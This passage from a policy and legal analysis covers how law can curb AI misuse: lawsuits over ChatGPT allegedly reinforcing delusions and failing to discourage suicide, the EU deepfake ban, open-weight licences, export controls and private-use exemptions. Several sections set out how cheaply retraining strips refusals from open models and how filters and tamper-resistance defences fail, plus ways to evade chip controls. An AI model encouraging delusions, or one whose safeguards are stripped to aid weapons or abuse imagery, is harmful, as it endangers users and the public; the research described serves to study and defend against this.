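American states have used more general laws against a model maker. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Many of the allegations concern harm to users, for example that ChatGPT encouraged delusions or failed to discourage suicide. The claims that ChatGPT assisted violence, or failed to discourage it, are closer to downstream misuse, because the victim may never have used the product. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users.

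The states are attacking OpenAI's claims about safety, which avoids some of the difficulties that defeated earlier plaintiffs. Mexico had to show that gun makers had aided particular illegal sales. A state that sues over a misleading claim has to show that the company told the public something false or deceptive, regardless of what the company wanted its users to do. This approach works less well against a developer that promises little, and SB 53 has the same weakness.

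The allegations about violence raise a harder question of cause. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT conversations that allegedly reinforced his delusions about her. The Supreme Court had excused social media companies partly because they treated ISIS like any other user and did little more than carry its posts. ChatGPT composes its own replies, so OpenAI can't as easily claim to be a passive carrier. But the plaintiffs must still show that the replies contributed to the killing and that a reasonable developer would have prevented them. The courts have not yet decided these questions.

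### Too vague or too weak?

Civil liberties groups fear that the EU ban will make providers too cautious. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights organisations including Amnesty International and Access Now, accepts that the harm is severe but calls the ban rushed and potentially too broad. It warns that the ban could affect sex workers, sexual health information and security research. It also argues that a provider should not be liable merely because someone can "jailbreak" a general-purpose system (trick it into ignoring its safeguards).

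The final text answers part of this. One successful jailbreak does not break the ban, and the definition of intimate images is fairly precise. But the text is vague about how good the safeguards must be. Suppose one image service blocks 99% of forbidden requests and another blocks 99.9%. A lawyer could not say with confidence whether both, one or neither has "sufficiently" reduced the risk. Official guidance could help by describing acceptable tests, but a fixed percentage would work poorly because a service's score depends on which requests the tester tries.

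Uncertainty also encourages providers to refuse lawful requests. A large provider risks a fine of 7% of its turnover for blocking too little, but no comparable penalty for blocking too much. If a stricter filter refused 1% of 20 million lawful requests a month, it would turn away 200,000, including some from doctors and artists.

Others think the rules protect victims too little. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. That phrase covers eight members, all women, whose manipulated images were still online, and 22 who appeared on pages that linked their names or portraits to tools for making such images. The second figure may be more relevant to what the ban has to do, since it shows how openly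 the tools' promoters target particular women.

Shultz and colleagues complain that EU rules apply after the harm is done, rely on victims to find and report the images, and put the heaviest duties on large platforms even though small, often offshore sites do most of the damage. The ban partly addresses the first complaint by regulating the tools. It applies to foreign providers that offer their systems in the EU, but an anonymous company abroad can ignore a fine. EU law also sets no fixed deadline for removing the images, whereas American and British rules now require platforms to remove them within 48 hours.

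One proposal combines duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars with liability for "failure to prevent" misuse, as in British law. Under the UK's Bribery Act, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar rule for image models would still excuse careful providers, but they would have to prove after an incident that they had been careful. It would also go considerably further than the Bribery Act, because a customer who misuses a model is not acting for its maker.

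Duties for intermediaries look more promising against nudifiers than stricter duties for model makers. The operator of a nudifier site already breaks the ban and may be impossible to find, but still needs others to process payments and direct visitors to the site. On 2 December the Commission used its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about nudifier apps on their services. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban to make large companies think harder about safeguards. That would have mattered with Grok, whose maker is easy to find and has a lot to lose.

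## Can any duty hold once model weights can be downloaded?

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its power to prevent misuse. Licences can forbid misuse, but no court appears to have enforced such a term against the user of an open model, and further training can cheaply undo even the best built-in safeguards. Duties work better if they bind the developer before it publishes the weights, or the companies that later host, adapt or run the model.

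### What publication gives up

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A fully open-source model also comes with its code and training data, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). The weights matter most for misuse because they are enough to run and retrain the model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how other people use their copies, cut those people off by closing their accounts, withdraw the copies or replace them with a safer version.

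A government can quickly stop access to a closed model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent the American developer Anthropic an unpublished letter ordering it to suspend foreign access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. By contrast, when the company Runway deleted its official download page for the open image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, other users put copies back on the same website.

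Updates are just as hard to force. If a developer learns that its published model gives useful help with a weapon, it can release a corrected version, but anyone who wants that help will keep the old one. Even honest users may not hear about the correction. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, points out that companies adapt and rename open models and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

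### What a licence can forbid

Some developers try to keep a hold on users through the licence that comes with the weights.

| Licence | Terms on misuse | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 licence | Users must follow a policy that bans military uses and malicious code, among other things | If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must delete the model |
| OpenRAIL-M, used for the first Stable Diffusion models | A list of banned uses, such as exploiting children and harassing people | Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must impose the same bans |
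| MIT licence, used for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu | None | Users must keep the copyright notice |

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) combine free access with bans on particular uses. Under the Stable Diffusion version, the developer also reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The developer had no technical means of restricting use remotely or checking which version users ran.

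Suppose a man in Ohio uses a Llama model to write malicious code, then uses the code to steal from a bank. Meta could sue him for breach of contract, but damages would cover only Meta's loss, which is close to zero for a model it gave away. A court could also order him to stop using the model and delete it. The bank is not a party to the licence, so it could sue under it only by showing that the licence was meant to benefit people in its position. It has little need to, because it can already sue him for the theft under ordinary law.

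Copyright offers stronger remedies, up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement in the United States, and it can be enforced against people who never agreed to the licence. But American copyright protects only human authorship. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that it covers weights, because a program computes them.

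Even if copyright protects model weights, breaking a licence's misuse clause may not infringe it. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software for cheating in an online game, a federal appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term concerns one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. A ban on harassment has no obvious connection with copying. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), another appeals court let a programmer bring a copyright claim when someone distributed his free software without the required credits. The RAIL rule that distributors must repeat the bans may therefore be easier to enforce than the bans themselves.

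Few enforcement cases are known. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at army institutions, had adapted an old Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta called any such use unauthorised, but it is not known to have sued anyone. When someone leaked the first Llama model in 2023, Meta sent copyright notices to websites, but the copies still spread. Microsoft had more success against a group that had used stolen credentials to make abusive images on its hosted AI service. It sued in December 2024, and a court let it seize one of the group's websites. Microsoft ran the service, so it had records of what the group had done.

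Licences are more effective against companies that have lawyers and assets to lose. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer can probably enforce that requirement, because a large company is easy to find and can pay.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

A safeguard inside the weights would not depend on finding the user. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which can remove its tendency to refuse.

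In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues used a method called TAR to try to stop attackers from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it. During training, they simulated such attacks and adjusted the weights so that the attacks achieved little. They reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of hostile retraining, each a small adjustment of the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other teams later found that TAR struggled to resist retraining and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

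Developers of such defences tend to overestimate them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which defenders often reported that their defences withstood thousands of training steps or more, while the best result in other researchers' tests was several hundred. In the paper's own tests of 21 open models, including five with added defences, every model became far more willing to answer harmful requests while keeping most of its abilities.

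A model that refuses to explain something usually still contains the information. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to stop models from learning dangerous material. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strict filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a second program in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that had been flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

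The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On one type of weapons-related biology test, they scored no better than chance. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards did.

Filtering has limits, some of which O'Brien and colleagues found. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool, although a person with that tool could read the same information. No defence they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied information. Filtering is also better suited to specialist knowledge that most users never need. Cyberattacks draw on the same programming skills as ordinary software work, so a developer could hardly filter out those skills and still offer a useful model.

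The bigger problem is that even a filter ten times as durable as earlier safeguards may be very cheap to undo. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filtering of the models in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who has suitable data and knows how to retrain a model. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of models that make predictions about proteins. This clearly weakened the larger models' performance on viruses, but about $80 of computing restored it even in the largest one.

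Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got further by suppressing knowledge during training as well as filtering it from the data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed 20 times as much retraining as one trained with filtering alone before it could predict medical papers as well as a normal model. The advantage was only threefold for their smallest model, so it may keep growing in larger models.

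The retraining still used only 2.1 million tokens. By the usual rule of thumb for training, that is about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or roughly half a minute on one H100 chip. But the suppressed model remained somewhat worse than the filtered one at answering medical questions, so retraining it to match a normal model on papers did not fully restore its abilities.

It is also hard to certify that a safeguard will last. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes rearranging the weights of the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model without changing its answers. The rearranged model then relearned the dangerous material more slowly than the strictly filtered one. At least in those tests, some of filtering's apparent advantage may have come from how the weights happened to be arranged. A regulator therefore can't treat proof that a developer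 removed the dangerous documents as proof that the model will resist retraining.

A law could still reasonably expect filtering as part of a developer's care, since it costs little and stops people who lack the skill or data to reverse it. The law could also require developers to test what their model can do once its safeguards are gone, since they can do this while they still hold the only copy. OpenAI ran such a test before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It retrained them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that they still fell short of its threshold for high risk.

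### Hosts, modifiers and cloud companies

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies still have some control over their distribution. Websites that host open models, such as Hugging Face, can stop further downloads. Hugging Face did so in 2022 with GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a forum notorious for racism, but by then people had downloaded it more than a thousand times. In the EU, these sites too risk liability if they knowingly leave illegal content up.

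This duty suits models made for a forbidden purpose. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making fake pictures of particular people, 96% of them women. The models had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. Many were on the website Civitai, which banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. A host can recognise a model that carries an actress's name, but has no such clue with a general image model that people can use for the same purpose.

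People who modify a model can also take on duties. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as training the original did. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

This test will almost never catch someone who strips out safeguards. The hostile retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. If the proportion were similar for a larger model, the retraining would be about 1/600 of the threshold. The rule sensibly spares paperwork for thousands of small companies that adapt models for ordinary work, but it is badly suited to preventing misuse. The EU's ban on sexual fakes is better suited to that, because anyone who turns an open model into a "nudifier" and offers it to the public is the provider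 of a new AI system, however little computing the change took.

Cloud companies that run open models for customers have the most control. They receive the requests, so they can filter and monitor them and suspend customers, much as the developer of a closed model can. Airbnb told Reuters it uses a few Chinese models, and only through approved US-based providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

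The size of the best open models makes a duty easier to enforce. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s, so most users will go through a company that runs the model for them, though smaller models can run at home. But a customer can instead rent 35 bare chips, for about $88 an hour at $2.50 each, and load the weights himself. The cloud company then generally can't read what he asks the model. A duty on companies that serve models would therefore catch careless misusers more often than skilled ones.

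### The control that left published weights alone

For a time, US export law controlled model weights, but only on paper. BIS created the control in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. An exporter would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Companies from the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could have received the weights without a licence if they stored them securely. BIS would normally have refused a licence for exports to anyone else.

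The control in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also covers foreign models trained with controlled chips, including fine-tuned versions. The rule warns cloud companies that they could be complicit if they help a customer from outside the allied group train such a model and the customer then exports it illegally. The companies were supposed to ask about the customer's plans before helping.

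Published weights were exempt, partly because US export rules generally do not cover technology that is freely available to the public. BIS also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. Meta's largest open model at that point, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well below the threshold. A ban on publication might also have conflicted with the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects computer source code, but no court has decided whether it protects weights.

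Under the exemption, a developer that BIS had refused a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil could still have published them for anyone to download, including that company. BIS also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, since restricting their export achieves little when foreigners can download a better model. Every strong open release would therefore have weakened the control. By July 2026, when Kimi K3 beat the leading American models on a major coding leaderboard, many closed models might have needed no licence.

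BIS confirms that it never enforced the Diffusion Rule, which included the control on model weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The control remained in the regulations until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight. There is therefore no evidence on whether such a control would have kept weights from leaking abroad.

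### Open-source exemptions in the EU

The AI Act exempts systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices, or fall under the rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI. A nudifier is therefore illegal even if it is released under such a licence.

Developers of open general-purpose models don't have to write the technical documentation that the act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If the model poses systemic risk, they lose the exemption and have the same duties as developers of closed models. Because they can't correct a published model, they have to do most of that work before release.

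Not every downloadable model counts as open source. The Commission's guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions, but they exclude models that developers charge for, limit to research or withhold from very large users. Llama 3.1 does not qualify because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use it.

The EU's new product liability rules similarly exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for defects.

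### Should developers publish at all?

Supporters of open release can point to the research described above. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could test them, and Hossain and colleagues could not have tested 21 models without the weights. Open models are also cheap. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Users of open models also do not depend on one company or government. After the order to Anthropic, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next.

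The best argument against restricting the release of model weights is that if an American developer withholds a model, a criminal can download a Chinese one that is nearly as good. The restriction then heavily burdens researchers and businesses while preventing little misuse. Other supplier duties fail for the same reason when a wrongdoer can use another supplier.

Opponents reply that publication is irreversible and that open models are now dangerous enough for this to matter. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that an American developer tested Zhipu's newest open model in September 2026 and found that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the committee, removing the Chinese model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars.

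There is also some evidence of real misuse. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial firms. According to public reports that the committee cites, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran that model on their own machines, DeepSeek could not have cut them off. The case doesn't show how much harder the attack would have been with a closed model or older hacking tools.

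The argument about substitutes is sound for a model that adds little to what people can already download, but it fails for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, because no substitute exists yet. Closed models do not stay ahead of open ones for long, but even five months gives banks and software makers time to find and fix their weaknesses. A duty to compare a model with the best open ones before release would separate the two cases without restricting most open models.

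### Proposals in Washington and Beijing

As of early December 2026, the United States had no general ban on Chinese open models. Commerce Department officials drafted rules against them in 2025, but colleagues who feared harm to innovation blocked the plan, according to an Axios report cited in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The release of Kimi K3 revived the idea. An order made public in October bars DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

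The House committees want to go further and ban all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Officials have also discussed making companies disclose publicly which Chinese models they use. To help American rivals, the committees recommend a national open-weight programme with public computing power. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

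Most of these measures address American companies' dependence on China. Uren finds the House report "a bit handwavy" about the security risks Chinese models pose to those companies, and prefers its plan for American alternatives. A rule on federal contractors will not stop criminals from using the models. Congress could make downloading them illegal, but that would deter law-abiding companies far more than criminals. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a Nikkei Asia report in which an employee of a Chinese laboratory fears such a ban. Nvidia opposes restrictions on open models, and has a commercial reason to, because the companies that run them need chips.

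China may do more to limit the supply. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on the weights of its most advanced models. The thresholds include 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists 10²⁶ training operations as another alternative. Press accounts differ on whether a model must also have been trained on data that China considers important. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register such exports in advance until the final rules take effect.

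The draft is much less strict on open models than these thresholds suggest. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, it would not cover technology already in the public domain, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. If Beijing instead examined each large model before its developer published the weights, it could block a dangerous release before anyone else had a copy.

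## How far do exemptions for private use weaken enforcement?

Many laws on misuse exempt private individuals. This does little harm when the misuse takes hundreds of chips, because few individuals could afford them. It matters much more when one graphics card is enough, as it is for making a sexual picture of a neighbour. Protection then depends on the supplier's safeguards and on ordinary criminal law. If the safeguards fail, criminal law helps little unless someone learns of the picture.

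An exemption can cover a kind of person, a quantity or a place.

| What is exempt | Example | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The EU AI Act spares individuals who use AI for private ends | Cost: an individual has no compliance staff |
| A quantity | A proposed treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored | Proportionality: small amounts of computing can usually do less harm |
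| A place | The US Constitution protects the possession of obscene material at home | Privacy: the police would have to search homes |

The reasons overlap. Investigating everyone who buys a $2,000 gaming card would cost far too much, and it would pry into a hobby.

### Private users under the EU AI Act

The AI Act exempts private users in two places. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity", as CMS quotes it. Article 2(10) exempts individuals engaged in a "purely personal" non-professional activity from the act's duties for deployers.

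The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes restricts the use of a system only where "the deployer" uses it to make the forbidden material. Read literally, the ban doesn't cover a man who makes a nude picture of a colleague for himself. The company that supplied the image editor would still break the ban if the misuse was foreseeable and its safeguards were inadequate.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* read the exemption more narrowly. They treat any activity that regularly earns a person money as professional, so someone who regularly sells fakes from home is a deployer. They also exclude crime from the exemption, even if the user gains nothing from it, because criminal activity "cannot be considered purely personal". Unlawful acts that are not crimes, such as a breach of data protection law, remain exempt, though the law they breach still applies.

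On this reading, the ban applies to a private user only if making the picture is already a crime where he lives, so it does not fill gaps in national law. Where the ban applies, it could in theory add a fine of up to €35 million, because the act's penalties for prohibited practices are not limited to companies. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, the ban does not prevent a criminal prosecution, but member states must respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same conduct.

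The guidelines are not binding and predate the deepfake ban, but a narrow reading has some support. EU data protection law has a similar exemption for household activity, and in 2014 the Court of Justice held that this exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. A court could similarly reason that a sexual picture of someone else is not a purely personal matter.

A private person might also be bound as a provider. Anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name counts as a provider under the act, and the guidelines note that "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. Article 2(10) exempts individuals only from the duties of deployers. A hobbyist who retrains an image model to undress people, and never shows it to anyone, may therefore break the ban as the maker of the tool, although he would be exempt if he had used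 somebody else's. Legislators probably did not intend this, and a court might well avoid the result.

The exemption is easy to defend for harmless private uses. The Commission's examples include a householder who uses facial recognition at their front door and an autistic person who uses software to read other people's emotions. Neither has a deployer's duties, but the company that sells the emotion software must still meet all the requirements for a high-risk system.

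### Which criminal laws cover the user?

Criminal laws differ on whether they punish making an image or only sharing it. The EU's directive on violence against women covers only people who share a sexual deepfake publicly. Italy's 2025 law on AI sets a penalty of one to five years in prison for passing on or publishing a harmful deepfake, but does not punish making one. In England and Wales, it has been an offence since February 2026 to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody else sees it.

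The law on child abuse images is stricter almost everywhere, but a 2011 EU directive lets member states exempt someone who makes a realistic image of an invented child and keeps it solely for private use. The exemption applies only if there is no risk that the image will spread and if the maker used no pornographic material showing a real child. AI makes the second condition hard to apply. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in a data set that developers had used to train image models, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. A prosecutor could argue that every picture from such a model makes some use of those abuse images, and a user could reply that he didn't know what was in the training data.

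British law has no such exemption. In England and Wales, it has long been a crime to make or possess an indecent image of a child that is a photograph or looks like one. In February 2025 the British government proposed, in its Crime and Policing Bill, to make it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator made or adapted for creating child abuse images. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison.

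An offence of possessing the tool helps the police when a suspect has deleted his pictures but kept the model. It covers private users and suppliers alike, so it does not matter whether the activity was professional. But it applies only to tools "made or adapted" to produce such pictures, which excludes an ordinary image model even if a user could get it to produce them. The difficult cases are models that someone has adapted to draw naked adults but that draw naked children equally well.

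### The opposite choice for explosives

EU law on explosives ingredients restricts the general public but exempts professionals. Hydrogen peroxide, for example, bleaches hair and disinfects wounds but is also an ingredient of homemade bombs. Regulation 2019/1148 bars members of the public from buying, possessing or using it at concentrations above 12%, though member states may license private buyers for concentrations up to 35%. A hairdresser or farmer who needs a restricted chemical for work can buy it without a licence.

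The seller has to tell the two groups apart. For each sale of a restricted chemical to a professional, it must ask for proof of identity, the buyer's trade and the intended use, unless it has checked the same buyer within the past year and the order is not unusual. It must keep the records for 18 months and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

The two EU laws differ because the products differ. Few people need concentrated peroxide at home, and weaker solutions are good enough for most household purposes, so the restriction puts little burden on the public. But private use accounts for much of the value of AI models, and most of it is harmless. Allowing only professionals to use image editors would take them away from millions of people to stop the small minority who misuse them.

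Exempting professionals also gives offenders a reason to pose as them. Before his attacks in Norway in 2011, Anders Breivik rented a farm and ordered several tonnes of fertiliser in its name. He used some of it in the bomb that killed eight people in Oslo. His orders looked normal for a farm. Some offenders will claim to belong to whichever group a law exempts, so sellers need a way to check the claim.

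### How much computing is personal?

US chip controls include a small concession for private buyers. Under May 2025 guidance from BIS, a home address is a warning sign only if the quantity is inconsistent with "individual/personal use". BIS does not specify a quantity. The concession removes only one warning sign, so an exporter still needs a licence to send a single H100 to a private address in Shanghai.

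Electricity use is a rough test of whether a buyer could plausibly run the chips at home. Two servers, each holding eight H100s and drawing 10 kilowatts, would use most of the 23 or so kilowatts supplied to a typical British house, and would be as loud as several vacuum cleaners. A seller could reasonably accept that a private customer wants one or two chips, but ask questions about an order for eight.

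Gaming cards are treated more leniently than data-centre chips. Both are subject to the main limit, a TPP of 4,800, but chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from a second limit, on performance relative to chip area. When the rules tightened in October 2023, Nvidia's RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,300, was over the main limit. Nvidia then released a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The 4090 D scores about 7.7 on BIS's measure of performance relative to area, and a data-centre chip with the same TPP would be controlled if it scored 5.92 or more.

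This exemption depends on how the maker designs and sells the card, but the buyer may use it for something else. Workshops in China have reportedly taken gaming cards apart, added memory and refitted them for servers. Nvidia's licence for its gaming software forbids use in data centres, but it is unlikely to deter a workshop that is already rebuilding the card. BIS could control such cards by dropping the exemption, but it would then have to license a product that people buy in ordinary shops.

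### Sixteen chips without an inspector

The clearest exemption for small amounts of computing is in a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow a group of chips outside monitored facilities only if it is no more powerful than 16 H100s (a total processing performance, or TPP, of 253,184) and has no more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total.

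The MIRI researchers wanted a limit high enough that ordinary people would not break it by accident, but low enough to make it difficult to train a large model on many small groups of chips. They estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and think individuals very rarely own more than 16.

More people could afford hardware near the limit than the price of 16 H100s suggests, because a prosperous enthusiast could buy gaming cards instead. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, so 37 of them stay within the limit. At the 2025 list price of $2,000 each, they would cost $74,000, not including the rest of the equipment. They would train a model considerably more slowly than 16 H100s, because they have less memory and worse connections between them.

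Owners of small clusters would escape inspection, but they would still have to obey the treaty's limits on training. A training run of more than 10²² operations would need approval, and one of more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would pass the lower limit in 18 days and the upper one in five years. An owner could therefore break the approval rule while inspectors had no right to enter the building. Owners are much less likely to break the upper limit, because few people would run half a million dollars' worth of chips for five years to train one illegal model.

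The exemption would become more dangerous as training methods improve. The treaty's drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same control over abilities, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to 0.2 after four. A single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, is equivalent to about 0.4 H100s, so governments would then have to monitor home computers. The drafters doubt this is possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable".

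They propose restricting research into better training methods so that the exempt amount can stay the same. This would protect computer owners' privacy by limiting what AI researchers are free to study. Without the research restrictions, either the exempt amount will have to shrink or private owners will be able to train increasingly capable models.

### Pictures kept at home

American law protects some private possession because it happens at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for keeping three reels of obscene film in his house. The Court said the state could regulate obscenity in public but had "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house", what to read or watch.

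Later decisions set limits on this protection. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the court allowed states to punish people for possessing sexual pictures of real children at home, because the trade in such pictures depends on abusing children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on computer-made pictures that involved no real child and were not necessarily obscene. Congress replaced that ban in 2003 with a narrower law against obscene pictures of children, which applies even if the child does not exist.

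The prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, tested the narrower law. According to prosecutors, he installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it draw genitals, and generated hundreds of realistic images of young children in sexual situations. They charged him with producing and distributing such images, sending them to a minor, and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge.

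A federal appeals court upheld that dismissal on 25 August 2026. In *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (Law.co, 2026), the judges accepted the government's concession that the images showed no real child. The government argued that offenders use such images to groom children, that the images make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for images of real children, and that investigators can no longer tell the two apart. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002, and that only the Supreme Court could overrule that decision.

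The judges were uneasy about the result, and two of the three wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance because AI images are now virtually indistinguishable from photographs. The 2002 decision had left room for the government to show a much stronger link between artificial images and abuse, but the government mostly repeated its old arguments. The court's own review of the research was inconclusive. In one official study, 43.9% of offenders sentenced for possession had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside that offence, but this doesn't show that the pictures caused the conduct.

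The ruling protects only the possession at home of obscene images of invented children. In 2002 the Supreme Court noted that altered photographs of real children harm those children, and it left the ban on them in place. Anderegg still faces the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. Production and distribution each carry at least five years in prison, while the possession charge had no minimum.

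The legal position of someone who makes such images but never shares them is less certain. Prosecutors could charge him with production, and he would argue that a right to keep a picture at home means little without a right to make it there. The appeals court did not have to decide this. The EU's ban on AI systems that make child abuse images has no equivalent gap for suppliers. CMS points out that the ban covers wholly artificial images, so a provider cannot argue in its defence that no real child was harmed.

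*Stanley* does not protect suppliers in the United States either. The appeals court repeated the Supreme Court's view that a right to possess obscene material at home does not give anyone a right to sell or deliver it. Congress could therefore require makers of image models to build in safeguards against such images without conflicting with *Stanley*, although the makers might raise other free-speech objections.

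### Unseen users and false individuals

Investigators found Anderegg because he allegedly sent images to a minor on Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the message to the national centre that collects such reports, and the police traced the account. The model ran on his own laptop, so no supplier saw his requests, and the police would probably never have found him if he had kept the images to himself.

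A law against private use therefore mostly catches people who also do something visible, such as sharing a picture, paying for a tool or boasting online. The law is still useful in those cases, because the police can charge someone with private use when they cannot prove the sharing. But it does very little to deter a careful person. If the chance of discovery is one in 1,000, even a five-year sentence works out to an expected punishment of less than two days.

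Businesses can also pose as individuals. A company that sells fake nudes can open a personal account with an image service, and a smuggler can hire people to carry chips. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal described a Chinese student who was paid $100 a chip to carry six Nvidia chips home from Singapore in luggage. Six chips could pass for one person's equipment. At six chips a trip, moving 800 chips would take 134 trips and cost only $80,000 in courier fees.

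A supplier can spot some businesses that pose as private individuals by their behaviour. A private customer rarely edits 5,000 photographs of different women in a week or pays through a company's bank account. A supplier that checks only the name on the account will miss these signs, as well as any business that spreads its work over 50 accounts. Splitting up computing power creates the same difficulty.

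### Fifty exempt clusters

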